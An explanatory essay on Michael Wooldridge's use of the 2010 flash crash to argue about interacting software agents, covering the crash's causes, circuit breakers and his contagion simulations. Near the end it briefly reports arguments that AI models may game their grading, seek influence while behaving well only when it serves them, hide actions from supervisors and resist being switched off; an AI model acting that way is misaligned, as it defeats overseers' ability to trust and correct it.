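# Michael Wooldridge on the 2010 flash crash and the risks of interacting AI agents

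## What happened in the crash of 6 May 2010

Michael Wooldridge is a computer scientist at the University of Oxford who helped found the study of multi-agent systems. He doubts that AI threatens human existence, but he has used the US stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 to show that automated agents can interact in ways nobody foresaw. That afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell to about 9% below its previous close, then regained more than half of the loss within 15 minutes. A flash crash is a deep fall in prices that happens within minutes and usually reverses.

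Wooldridge defines an agent as a computer system that acts on its own in some environment to meet objectives that someone has delegated to it. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact, each pursuing its own owner's objectives. For example, two online booksellers might each leave their pricing to a program. The first seller's program always charges 2% less than the second's. The second seller has better reviews, so its program always charges 10% more than the first's. Every round of updates multiplies both prices by 0.98 × 1.10, or about 1.08, and after thirty rounds a $20 book costs about $190. Neither seller wanted that price, and neither program would have reached it if the rival's price had stayed fixed. This is emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of a whole system that none of its parts would produce alone. It is driven by a feedback loop, a process whose output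 becomes its input, so that a change can amplify itself.

### The market before the crash

An exchange matches trades from an order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and to sell. Savani's *High-Frequency Trading*, a 2012 column in a magazine series that Wooldridge edited, gives an example. The cheapest seller offers 13 shares at $100.50, the next offers 12 at $101.00, and the best bid from a buyer is $99.50. Somebody who orders 20 shares at whatever price is available gets 13 at $100.50 and 7 at $101.00, and the gap between the best bid and the best offer widens from $1 to $1.50. Similarly, a large sale uses up bids from the highest down, and the fewer bids there are, the further the price falls. Liquidity is how easily something can be bought or sold at about its current price, and here it depends on how many orders are waiting close to that price.

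Market makers supply much of a market's liquidity. They continuously offer both to buy and to sell, earn the gap between the two prices, and try to avoid building up large holdings. By 2010 many of them were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second without a human deciding on each trade.

The trouble on 6 May began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. In May 2010 one contract was worth a little over $50,000. The E-mini trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and no trader has a duty to keep making a market in it. For *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues had the records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They classified just 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, and on the earlier days these 16 made about 34% of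 all trading volume. They held very little compared with how much they traded, and their combined position never went above roughly 4,000 contracts. The combined position of the slower market makers never went above 1,500.

### The afternoon of 6 May

Investors were already uneasy about Greece's finances and the British election. The Dow had lost 161 points by 2 p.m. Eastern time, according to *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chair's testimony to the Senate two weeks later.

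At 2:32 a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. These details come from a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator, published in autumn 2010, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote at length. Reuters identified the company as Waddell & Reed.

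High-frequency traders were among the first to buy, along with longer-term investors and arbitrageurs, who trade on price gaps between linked markets. The arbitrageurs bought the now cheaper futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market. The high-frequency traders had never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could absorb little of the 75,000-contract order. They soon began to sell, and aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts as prices fell further. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, citing the joint report, says the combined selling took the futures down about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44.

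Then the high-frequency traders began rapidly passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total trading volume, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

That churning matters because the sell program set its selling rate by trading volume. In an invented example, everybody else trades 1,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells 9% of the previous minute's total. If the program's buyers keep what they buy, each contract it sells adds one to the volume, but if high-frequency traders resell each contract nine times within the minute, it adds ten.

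| Minute | Program sells, buyers keep the contracts | Program sells, each contract resold nine times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 98 | 171 |
| 3 | 99 | 244 |
| 4 | 99 | 310 |
| 5 | 99 | 369 |
| Eventually | 99 | 900 |

In the second case, the program ends up selling nine times as fast, even though no new investor has arrived and nobody wants more contracts than before. With eleven resales, its selling rate would grow without limit, because each contract sold would add twelve to the volume and 9% of twelve is more than one. The real effect was milder. High-frequency traders made up about half the volume in the frantic seconds, so their trading roughly doubled the total to which the 9% rule applied. Even on an ordinary day, they made up a third of the volume.

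By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini order book, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. At that second, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb.

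Shares hit bottom slightly later. Some firms that normally supplied liquidity had stopped buying. Schapiro testified that this may have been because their risk models showed too much danger. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder bids at absurd levels that traders post to satisfy a rule that they must quote on both sides. One stock opened above $40, traded at one cent, and closed above $40. Procter & Gamble fell about 36%. A few shares rose to $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back at its level before the drop.

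The usual figure for the Dow's fall is 998 points, while Schapiro's minute-by-minute data give 996, or 9.16%. Both are measured from the previous day's close. The Dow had lost about 420 of those points by 2:42, then lost another 573 in five minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) combines the two declines in its abstract, which puts the loss at about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. The Dow finished the day down 348 points.

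Published figures for the money lost vary more widely. LBC's *'Hound of Hounslow' trader Navinder Sarao, who caused 2010 flash crash* (2020) gives "billions", UC Santa Cruz (2016) nearly $1 trillion, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) $1 trillion, and Savani more than $1 trillion. All refer to the temporary fall in market value, some more loosely than others. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of shares. If a company has a million shares and the price slips from $40 to $36 on the sale of a single share, its market value falls by $4 million although only one share has changed hands. Investors therefore did not lose a trillion dollars that afternoon. The people who lost money were those who sold near the bottom in trades that the exchanges let stand, and whoever bought from them gained.

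### What caused it

Most investigators accept this timeline but disagree about what set off the fall and how far it makes sense to blame any one party.

In the joint report, the trigger is a single firm's order, but most of the account is about how other traders and their programs responded. On the day the report was published, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in a statement, *Crash Cart*, that "there was no one culprit". Waddell & Reed did not accept that its order was even the trigger. It replied, in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, that 75,000 contracts were about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is poor. Volume counts a contract every time it changes hands, and the shortage was in the number of contracts that traders would hold on to. High-frequency traders and market makers together never held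 more than 6,000 contracts.

The data firm Nanex argued that high-frequency traders started the fall, rather than only making it worse, by sending orders that used up the market's remaining liquidity. Savani gave that view some weight in 2012, but the trading records are evidence against it. Kirilenko and colleagues measured, second by second, how these traders' holdings moved with prices, and found no significant change in the pattern while prices were collapsing. The pattern did change for slower market makers. Long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, several times the most that high-frequency traders had ever been willing to hold.

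High-frequency traders could have made the crash worse without changing how they traded. On the calm days before it, they already accounted for about 55% of the aggressive selling just before a price dropped a notch, against 34% in general. They were quick to sell to bidders whose bids were about to vanish. That habit normally costs slower traders a few dollars, but it can push prices down hard when few bids are left. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, found that in flash crashes such traders use up liquidity when it is scarcest and deepen the fall. "Amplified" therefore seems the right word. This account also depends most on interaction, since it doesn't require any program to malfunction or even behave unusually. However, an early version of the Kirilenko study fed into the joint report, so the two are not independent sources.

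A third explanation is the use of intermarket sweep orders in the stock market. US rules generally protect the best price on any exchange, but a sweep order may trade at a worse price on one exchange if the trader simultaneously sends orders to the exchange with the better one. Traders use these orders when they want to trade quickly. McInish, Upson and Wood (2014), in *The flash crash*, found that sweep orders made up over 65% of the selling in the shares that fell most, and they believe that this contributed to the crash. Chakravarty, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Clean Sweep*, put the orders at 41% of volume in an earlier sample. On this explanation too, the fault lies with many traders together and no one in particular. But frightened traders would use sweep orders in any crash, whatever its cause, and the E-mini, which trades on only one exchange, fell first. Sweep orders may well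 explain why some shares fell so far in the crash, but they are unlikely to have started it.

A later account of the crash centres on one man. In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from a bedroom in his parents' house in west London, on American charges of spoofing, which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them to mislead other traders about supply and demand. The CFTC (2015) said his program kept four to six huge sell orders in the book, at least three or four price steps from the best offer, where everyone could see them but hardly anyone would trade with them. On 6 May these orders totalled between $170 million and more than $200 million, or 20–29% of the whole sell side, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud,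 and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention.

Sarao admitted to much less than causing the crash, though headlines have called him the man who caused it. He cancelled the orders at 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. The CFTC alleged that he had run the program on more than 400 trading days, and the commentary *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* points out that a habit cannot by itself explain one extraordinary afternoon. Aldrich and colleagues, quoted in *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash, and sided with the joint report. He may still have thinned out the market just before it became short of buyers, but the claim that he was the sole cause does not fit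 the evidence.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading after a large price move. The American stock market had one in May 2010, but the fall of 9.16% was too small to trigger it. Within two weeks the exchanges had proposed another for individual shares. If the share price of any S&P 500 company moved more than 10% in five minutes, trading in that share would pause for five minutes across the American market.

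It was important for a pause in trading to apply everywhere. The New York Stock Exchange already had a mechanism that slowed trading in a share when its price moved too fast, but on 6 May other exchanges kept trading at full speed. Some traders told the SEC that orders had gone to those exchanges instead and that the slowdown had made liquidity worse, though others thought it had attracted buyers. During the E-mini's five-second pause, orders could not move elsewhere because the contract traded in only one place. The pause broke the loop between falling prices and automatic selling, and buyers came back, perhaps because it gave them time to.

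The SEC approved the new pauses in June 2010. In 2013 the exchanges began to replace them with "limit up-limit down" bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price. They also lowered the first threshold for a market-wide trading halt to a 7% fall in the S&P 500. These rules cover shares, but the market for US government bonds had a similar sudden price swing on 15 October 2014.

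## What Wooldridge argues from the crash

Circuit breakers deal with one market at a time, but Wooldridge treats the crash as an example of what can happen wherever people leave trading to programs. His other work suggests that similar trouble could arise well outside finance. He has made this case in short remarks over several years, so readers have to infer some of the steps in his argument.

### What he has said about the crash

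Savani wrote the 2012 column on high-frequency trading, the earliest text that people might mistakenly credit to Wooldridge, who edited the series. In it, Savani suspects that high-frequency traders caused the crash and complains that regulators cannot test a new rule before they impose it, because they have no realistic simulation of the market.

*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018), which Wooldridge wrote with Paulin and Calinescu, simulates trouble that starts when a fund sells about as heavily as the mutual-fund company did on 6 May 2010.

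Wooldridge made his clearest statement about the crash in an October 2020 interview with ACM (2020), a professional society for computer scientists. Asked why he had helped to organise a conference on AI in finance, he replied that software agents now drive the world's trading markets and have shown "unpredictable and undesirable dynamics" in many situations, giving the 2010 crash as his example. He said that if programs are to trade on people's behalf, people need to understand and manage those dynamics and know how to intervene safely. He said much of his research was about this.

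A five-year fellowship worth more than £3.5 million has since funded more of that research. The University of Oxford's *Turing AI Fellowships* page describes it as a continuation of his work on the causes of flash crashes. But in public interviews and lectures since 2023, he has mostly talked about language models, hype and misinformation.

Wooldridge makes his argument from the crash in papers and interviews rather than in his popular books. *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020) is an introduction to AI, and *Life Lessons from Game Theory* (2026) presents twenty-one lessons about strategic thinking. The publisher's list of examples from the 2026 book includes Atlantic overfishing and the Cuban Missile Crisis but not the crash.

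### The argument step by step

Put together, his remarks suggest an argument with five steps:

1. People delegate decisions to software agents. Wooldridge states this about trading and expects it to become true of daily life.
2. The agents interact, and each serves its own owner. He states this as well. If my agent tries to do the best for me and yours tries to do the best for you, he told ACM, their interaction is strategic.
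3. Someone who understands each agent separately still can't predict what they will do together. This is a reconstruction. Wooldridge says only that trading systems have behaved unpredictably and, elsewhere, that some properties of a system emerge from the interaction of many agents.
4. Things can go wrong faster than people can react. This is also a reconstruction, based on his remarks that the programs trade without human intervention and that the market lost billions within minutes.
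5. People therefore need to understand such systems and know how to intervene safely. He states this about trading programs. Applying it to every kind of agent is an inference.

Few people would dispute that trading firms delegate decisions to programs or that the programs affect one another. The claim that agents' combined behavior is unpredictable is too strong if it means that no amount of knowledge could predict it. Anyone who knew the rules of both booksellers' programs could have worked out that prices would rise by about 8% a round. The rise was surprising to someone who looked at each program alone. Wooldridge also recommends trying to understand agents, which would have little point if no one could ever predict how they behave together.

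He has spent much of his career on tools for doing so, including simulation and game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In 2011 he won a five-year European grant for a project that developed software to automate the game-theoretic analysis of multi-agent systems. Such an analysis typically looks for equilibria, which are combinations of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice.

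An invented example shows why this can be hard even when everyone's aims are known. Two market makers must decide whether to keep bidding while prices fall. If both keep bidding, the price steadies and each earns $2,000. If only one does, it absorbs all the selling and loses $10,000, while the other earns nothing. If both stop, neither earns anything and the price collapses. Each firm does better to bid if the other bids and to stop if the other stops, so there are two equilibria, one in which the price steadies and one in which it collapses.

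Which outcome occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose a firm thinks there is an 85% chance that the other will keep bidding. Bidding is then worth 0.85 × $2,000 − 0.15 × $10,000, or $200 on average. At 80% it is worth −$400, and the firm should stop. The tipping point is about 83%. A small loss of confidence can therefore leave the market without buyers, even though neither firm's aims have changed and neither program has a fault. An outsider who knew both firms' aims still could not predict the outcome from them alone.

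In the same example, the exchange could "intervene" by covering most of a lone bidder's loss. If the bidder lost $2,000 instead of $10,000, the tipping point would drop from 83% to 50%, and the calm outcome would hold even if traders were much less sure that others would bid. *Professor Michael Wooldridge*, his profile page at Hertford College, Oxford, where he is a fellow, describes his current research as identifying and managing the equilibria of programs that interact in this way.

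If a market can collapse before a person has understood what is happening, people have to set up the intervention in advance, as the Chicago exchange had done with its five-second pause. Savani discussed two other options. Regulators could impose a minimum delay on orders, perhaps a tenth of a second. That would end the race to be a thousandth of a second faster, but trading would still be too fast for human judgement. Or they could adopt an idea from Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan and let trades happen only at fixed intervals, such as once a minute, which would have allowed about five rounds of trading during the steepest five minutes of the Dow's fall.

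Either change might cause unexpected harm, which is presumably why Wooldridge says "safely". When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading on 6 May, some traders thought this made things worse. There is some evidence that simulation can help. Savani describes a model of the NASDAQ stock exchange, built in 1998 to study what would happen if prices could move in smaller steps. One of its six predictions was that parasitic trading strategies would become more common. NASDAQ made the change in 2001, and the data strongly supported all six. But Savani thought a useful model of high-frequency trading would have to be orders of magnitude more complicated.

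### From trading programs to personal assistants

Wooldridge would like many more agents to deal with each other. He told ACM that researchers in the early 1990s imagined software that would work for its owner much as a human assistant does. Siri and Alexa have delivered part of that, but he had also expected them to talk to each other. He asked why his Siri should call you to arrange a meeting when it could contact your Siri directly. He remains convinced that communication between agents must be a central part of AI's future.

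Assistants of this kind would need what the University of Oxford calls social skills, the ability to cooperate, coordinate and negotiate. They would also meet agents whose owners have different goals. Wooldridge is using large language models to build more powerful agents for such encounters, according to *Fellows Community*, a page from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. The page adds that the many theoretical studies of these systems have so far had only marginal practical impact.

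If this hope comes true, the problem will no longer be confined to finance. Suppose every assistant holds three slots in its owner's calendar for each meeting it is arranging, so that at least one is likely to suit the other side. As held slots fill the calendars, fewer of the remaining slots match, so the assistants start to hold five, then eight. Before long, people with two real meetings a week appear fully booked. The owners are worse off even though each assistant has done its job. There is also no central exchange that could pause everything for five seconds.

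Both the example and, so far, the generalisation are invented. Wooldridge discussed assistants and the crash in separate answers in the same interview and did not connect them. His definition of an agent connects them because it covers both calendar assistants and trading programs.

### The contrast with superintelligence

Wooldridge is much less worried about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. In the singularity, one popular account of how it might arrive, machines become as intelligent as people, use that intelligence to make themselves smarter, and eventually escape human control. His book *The Road to Conscious Machines* contains the heading "The Singularity Is Bullshit". When Bi (2025) asked him about the singularity in *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge*, Wooldridge called the story "deeply implausible".

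In 2020 Wooldridge said that people outside the field see a machine beat everyone at the board game Go and wrongly conclude that an intelligence explosion must be near. In 2023 he told Evans (2023), in *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?*, that nobody had given him a plausible scenario for how AI might be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He said that anyone who looks at how ChatGPT works will see that it isn't going to crawl out of the computer and take over, and he called it a statistical algorithm with no mind behind it.

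His other complaint is that existential risk takes up so much attention that people fail to discuss harms that are already happening. This could be true even if the existential risk were real. It is a reason to divide up time and money differently, but it isn't evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

Wooldridge understands why others worry. He told Bi that they multiply a low probability by an enormous harm. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction comes to eight million expected deaths, more than enough to justify serious work. Wooldridge calls the scenario implausible, but to answer this argument fully he would have to show that the probability is far lower than one in a thousand, or that such numbers are too speculative to multiply.

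Wooldridge didn't directly contrast the crash with superintelligence in 2020, so that contrast is also a reconstruction. When he listed the problems that "Hollywood" fears push aside, he named algorithmic bias, fake news, and AI systems that monitor and direct a worker's every action. He mentioned the crash later, in his answer about finance. It still looks like an ideal example for somebody with his views, since it was a real failure of automated agents and involved no superintelligence.

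### Where interacting agents rank among his worries

Wooldridge does not name interacting agents as his main concern in any of these interviews. In 2023 he was most concerned about misuse and about companies releasing unsafe products. He described a teenager with medical symptoms who is too embarrassed to see a doctor and gets bad advice from a chatbot, and he predicted that people would die because products lacked proper safeguards. He also feared misinformation in the coming British, American and Indian elections. He discussed multi-agent systems too, but as research that excited him. For example, one language model might write a text while another criticises it, until they agree on something factual.

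The topic list for Bi's interview, *The First 80 years of AI, and What Comes Next*, also lists the subjects separately. "The Real AI Threat We Should Worry About" begins nine minutes in, and "Why Multi-Agent AI Is the Future" begins almost an hour later.

In February 2026 Wooldridge warned of a "Hindenburg" accident, named after the German airship whose fire in 1937 destroyed public confidence in airships. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) gives two of his scenarios, a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. He predicts an accident of this kind because commercial pressure is making companies rush AI products to market. He is partly concerned for AI itself, since one such disaster could end public trust in it.

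A bad software update is a different kind of failure from a flash crash, because it copies a single fault into thousands of vehicles. Testing each product more thoroughly is a good defence against that accident, which Wooldridge now warns about, but a poor one against a crash like that of May 2010, when there may have been no faulty program to find.

His lecture at the Royal Society that month was also about the failings of individual systems. The Royal Society's announcement, *This is not the AI we were promised* (2026), describes systems like ChatGPT as remarkable but puzzling. According to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), he said that such systems are often inconsistent and fail unpredictably, and contrasted them with conventional programs that compute precise, reliable answers to well-defined problems. The program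 that sold 75,000 E-minis was conventional, and the market collapsed even though the program followed its 9% rule.

### Objections to the contrast

Critics can reply that interacting agents may cause accidents in the next few years and a superintelligence may still be dangerous later. The precautions also overlap. Wooldridge wants people to be able to intervene safely in systems of trading programs, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists kill switches among the ways to stop a rogue AI agent.

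The trading programs of 2010, however, did nothing to resist the five-second pause, so the crash is poor evidence about AI systems that might resist being stopped, and it can't show whether such systems are coming. Axios reports that before AI could cause humanity to lose control, it would have to become much better at carrying out long plans on its own, hiding its actions from its supervisors, getting into real-world systems and stopping people from switching it off. Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems are not capable of causing a loss of control, but also mentions recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

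The crash also raises objections to two of Wooldridge's own arguments. He says that nobody has given him a plausible scenario for an existential catastrophe. But hardly anyone in April 2010 could have described how a single hedging order would help send shares in large companies to one cent and back within half an hour. If the crash shows that interacting agents do things nobody foresaw, the lack of a detailed scenario is weak evidence of safety. Wooldridge could answer that there had been a general warning, since people had already blamed computerised trading for worsening the crash of October 1987, and that an AI takeover has no such precedent. He could also say that "something unforeseen might happen" would justify any fear at all. Both points are fair, but they only weaken this objection.

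His remark that there is no mind inside ChatGPT has a similar weakness, because the trading programs had no minds either and his own definition of an agent doesn't require one.

Other critics might instead say that the example is too mild. Share prices recovered most of their losses within the hour, so the crash shows little about irreversible harm. One reply is that the recovery was partly luck. According to *Equilibria and Convergence in Fire Sale Games* (2022), a mathematical study of how forced sales spread between investors who hold the same assets, prices may not always bounce back after a flash crash. Even a brief fall can do lasting damage. After a 9% fall, a fund with $100 million in shares and $92 million in debts would have $91 million in shares, less than it owes. If its lenders made it sell then, it would be insolvent even if prices recovered twenty minutes later.

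The crash supports the claim that interacting agents can cause sudden and expensive surprises. But a bankrupt fund is a far smaller harm than human extinction, so the claim that these agents could cause a permanent catastrophe needs other evidence.

Some prominent researchers think catastrophe is the more urgent problem. On the day of Wooldridge's Royal Society lecture, Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reported a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that the race between AI companies could risk human extinction. Russell and Wooldridge both blame commercial competition but expect it to lead to different disasters.

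In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described how people might lose control. Training rewards AI models for scoring well on what people can measure, rather than for doing what people want, so a capable model may learn to game its grading. Training could also produce models that seek influence and behave well only as long as that serves them.

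In 2023 and 2025, Wooldridge answered arguments of this kind by saying that ChatGPT has no mind and plainly can't take over, and that the story of machines improving themselves out of control is implausible. These answers don't fully address Christiano's point, because a model can learn to game its grading without having a mind or improving itself. The 2010 sell program had a simple version of the same flaw, since its 9% rule used trading volume as a stand-in for willing buyers. Wooldridge's reply would be stronger if he asked how a model gets from gaming its grading to taking over, since that step needs many of the abilities on Axios's list.

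## How a crash spreads in the simulations Wooldridge co-authored

Wooldridge's most detailed study of how trading programs interact is *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, written with his Oxford colleagues Paulin and Calinescu and published in a peer-reviewed economics journal in January 2019. It presents an agent-based model, a simulation in which each participant follows its own rules and researchers observe what happens when they interact.

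Earlier models usually either simulated a single order book in detail or covered many investors with overlapping holdings. The first kind could reproduce a flash crash but not its spread to other assets. The second kind assumed that prices fall in proportion to the amount sold, an assumption that fails in a flash crash, when hardly any bids remain. Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge combined the two kinds of model.

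### The traders

Each asset in the model has its own order book and traders. The traders come from a 2012 model by Paddrik and colleagues, and their behaviour is based on what Kirilenko and colleagues observed on 6 May 2010. A tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change.

| Trader | Number | Average time between orders | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small traders | 6,500 | 2 hours | Place tiny orders at random prices |
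| Fundamental buyers and sellers | 2,500 | 1 minute | Trade when the price beats their own valuation, but stop if it moves more than 70 ticks in a minute |
| Opportunistic traders | 1,600 | 2 minutes | Buy or sell at random, as if reacting to news |
| Market makers | 320 | 20 seconds | Bid and offer at once, but stop if the price moves more than 24 ticks in a minute |
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 0.35 seconds | Lean towards buying when bids outnumber offers |

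For example, if the best bids total 300 shares and the best offers total 100, a high-frequency trader buys with a probability of 300/400, or 75%. Once it holds 120 shares, its maximum, it sells to whoever is bidding. To save computing time, the researchers cut the number of traders by a factor of up to 32.

They then added a distressed seller, which must sell a large holding whatever the price. Like the mutual-fund company's program in 2010, it sells an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. In a test with one asset, the bids almost vanished and the price collapsed, then recovered once the selling ended.

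A crash was much more likely when the seller placed larger orders or left shorter gaps between them. For any given gap, there was an order size below which crashes hardly ever happened. Two sellers who each place an order every 20 seconds have the same effect as one who places an order of the same size every 10 seconds, so two sellers who are each too slow to cause a crash alone can cause one together.

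### From a falling price to a forced sale

In the full model, investment funds borrow from a bank to buy several assets each. A fund's capital is its own money, and its leverage is its loan divided by its capital. Since the fund invests everything it has, this is the same as

leverage = (value of assets ÷ capital) − 1.

When prices fall, a fund's loan stays the same but its capital shrinks, so its leverage rises. If leverage rises too far above its starting level, the bank makes a margin call, demanding that the fund bring it back down. A real fund might pay in more money, but the funds in the model have no spare cash, so they have to sell assets. A fund defaults when its losses exceed its capital, because it can then no longer repay the whole loan. The bank takes over its assets and keeps selling them.

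Suppose a fund has $1 million in capital and a $3 million loan, so it holds $4 million in shares at a leverage of 3. If its shares fall by a fraction *x*, they are worth 4(1 − *x*) million dollars and its capital is 1 − 4*x* million. Its leverage is now

4(1 − *x*) ÷ (1 − 4*x*) − 1 = 3 ÷ (1 − 4*x*).

The bank divides the fund's current leverage by its starting leverage of 3 and makes a margin call if the result exceeds a fixed tolerance. A fall of about 0.25% in the value of the fund's assets is enough to trigger a call if the tolerance is 1.01, rising to about 0.73% if it is 1.03. A fall of 25% wipes out the fund's capital.

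After a 0.25% fall, the fund has lost about $10,000. To return to a leverage of 3, it has to cut its loan by three times that amount, so it sells about $30,000 in shares. If those sales push prices down, it loses money on the shares it still holds and has to sell again. Other funds that own the same shares also lose money and may get margin calls of their own. Any fund that gets one sells some of everything it owns, which spreads the crash to shares that had not yet fallen.

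The same arithmetic for the three levels of leverage that the researchers studied most closely shows how much borrowing matters:

| Starting leverage | Fall that triggers a margin call (tolerance 1.01) | Fall that triggers a margin call (tolerance 1.03) | Forced sales per dollar lost | Fall that wipes out capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.40% | 1.17% | $1.50 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.33% | 0.97% | $2.00 | 33% |
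| 3 | 0.25% | 0.73% | $3.00 | 25% |

### Sudden collapse

The main simulations in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* had 50 funds and 50 assets. Each run lasted 100,000 steps of 50 milliseconds, or about 83 minutes of trading. A fifth of the way through each run, the researchers introduced a distressed seller with enough of one randomly chosen asset to make it crash, and then did not intervene again. They counted any fall of 5% within five minutes as a flash crash.

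Wooldridge and his co-authors first gave each fund a random selection of about half of the assets and tried 210 combinations of leverage, capital and margin tolerance. Almost no funds defaulted when they were small and borrowed little. Beyond a certain point nearly all of them did, with only a narrow range between these outcomes. When the researchers studied this range more closely, they found that whenever more than 5% of the funds defaulted, every fund did.

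A feedback loop can produce such a sharp boundary. Suppose each dollar of forced sales causes another 80 cents of forced sales. An initial $1 million then leads to $5 million in total, and the selling stops. If each dollar causes another $1.10, the sales keep growing until the funds have nothing left to sell. A small change in leverage can move the market from one case to the other.

Crashes spread from asset to asset within minutes. The 2018 version of the study gives the fastest spread as about 200 crashes a minute, and equates this to five minutes between the first crash and the point when 80% had happened. Those figures don't match, since 40 crashes at that rate would take only 12 seconds. But even five minutes is very little time for a regulator to find out what is happening and decide what to do.

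More tolerant lending greatly slowed the spread. For funds like the one in the example, the spread almost stopped once the tolerance was above 1.03. So the market collapsed when funds began selling after a fall of a quarter of a percent, but mostly held when they began selling only after a fall of three quarters of a percent.

### Diversification and crowding

Investors usually diversify, or spread their money over many assets, to reduce risk. In the simulations, this worked when funds borrowed little. At a leverage of 1.5, there were no cascades of defaults once each fund held at least three quarters of the assets. At a leverage of 2, the danger was greatest when funds held 5–10% of the assets and declined as they diversified further. At a leverage of 3, diversification didn't help. The safest arrangement was for each fund to hold a single asset that no other fund held.

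Diversification can prevent crashes or spread them, depending on how much a fund has borrowed. In an invented example, it takes $50,000 of forced selling to crash any one asset, and a fund has to sell $300,000. If it holds 3 assets, it sells $100,000 of each and they all crash. If it holds 30, it sells $10,000 of each and none does. But if the fund has borrowed so much that it must sell $3 million, it sells $100,000 of each of its 30 assets and all 30 crash, whereas a fund with 3 assets would have crashed only those 3. In the simulations, diversification made a cascade unlikely at lower leverage, but the rare cascades still usually took down nearly every fund.

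Portfolios are crowded when many funds favour the same few assets. Crowding usually made a collapse more likely, as one would expect. At a leverage of 3, however, it made a collapse less likely if each fund held more than a handful of assets. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had found this. The benefit remained even when every fund held every asset, which was especially odd because crowding could then affect only how much of each asset a fund held.

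They suspected that the benefit of crowding came from these unequal amounts, and it disappeared when they reran the simulation with increasingly equal holdings. In a crowded market, funds put their largest investments into the same favourites and little into everything else. If a fund has 1% of its money in a neglected asset that falls 5%, it loses 0.05% overall, which is too little to trigger a margin call in the example above. With 10% in a favourite, the same fall loses it 0.5% and forces it to sell.

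Cascades also often started in neglected assets, however. The protection from crowding also depends on the researchers' decision to make every asset equally likely to crash first. A real crash may well start in a popular asset, as it did in 2010 with the heavily traded E-mini, and crowding would then offer no such protection.

### Crashes without intelligence

None of these traders learns, plans or tries to outwit the others. Economists call them zero-intelligence traders, although some react to fast price moves or to the balance of bids and offers. The simulated market collapses anyway, so a crash doesn't require clever or malicious programs. The real crash is weaker evidence for this because trading firms keep their programs secret, and one program could have been doing something nobody knew about, whereas the researchers know every rule in the simulation. They didn't test smarter traders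 for comparison, so we can't tell from the results whether intelligence would make a market safer or more dangerous.

In the study, Wooldridge and his co-authors also state one step in his argument more directly than he does in interviews. They write that interacting agents produce phenomena that "cannot be predicted from an understanding of agent behaviour alone". Their crowding result is a good example, because it surprised them even though they had programmed every trader and fund themselves, and they needed more experiments to explain it.

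### Precautions and circuit breakers

Because the crashes spread so quickly, the researchers concluded that precautions may work better than intervention during a crash. Their results support less borrowing and more tolerant margin terms. A cash reserve would have the same effect as more tolerant terms, since a fund could use it to meet a margin call without selling anything.

With more tolerance, the bank risks a larger loss, and a fund that starts selling later has more to sell. In the example, the fund would have to sell about $87,000 in shares at a tolerance of 1.03, compared with $30,000 at 1.01.

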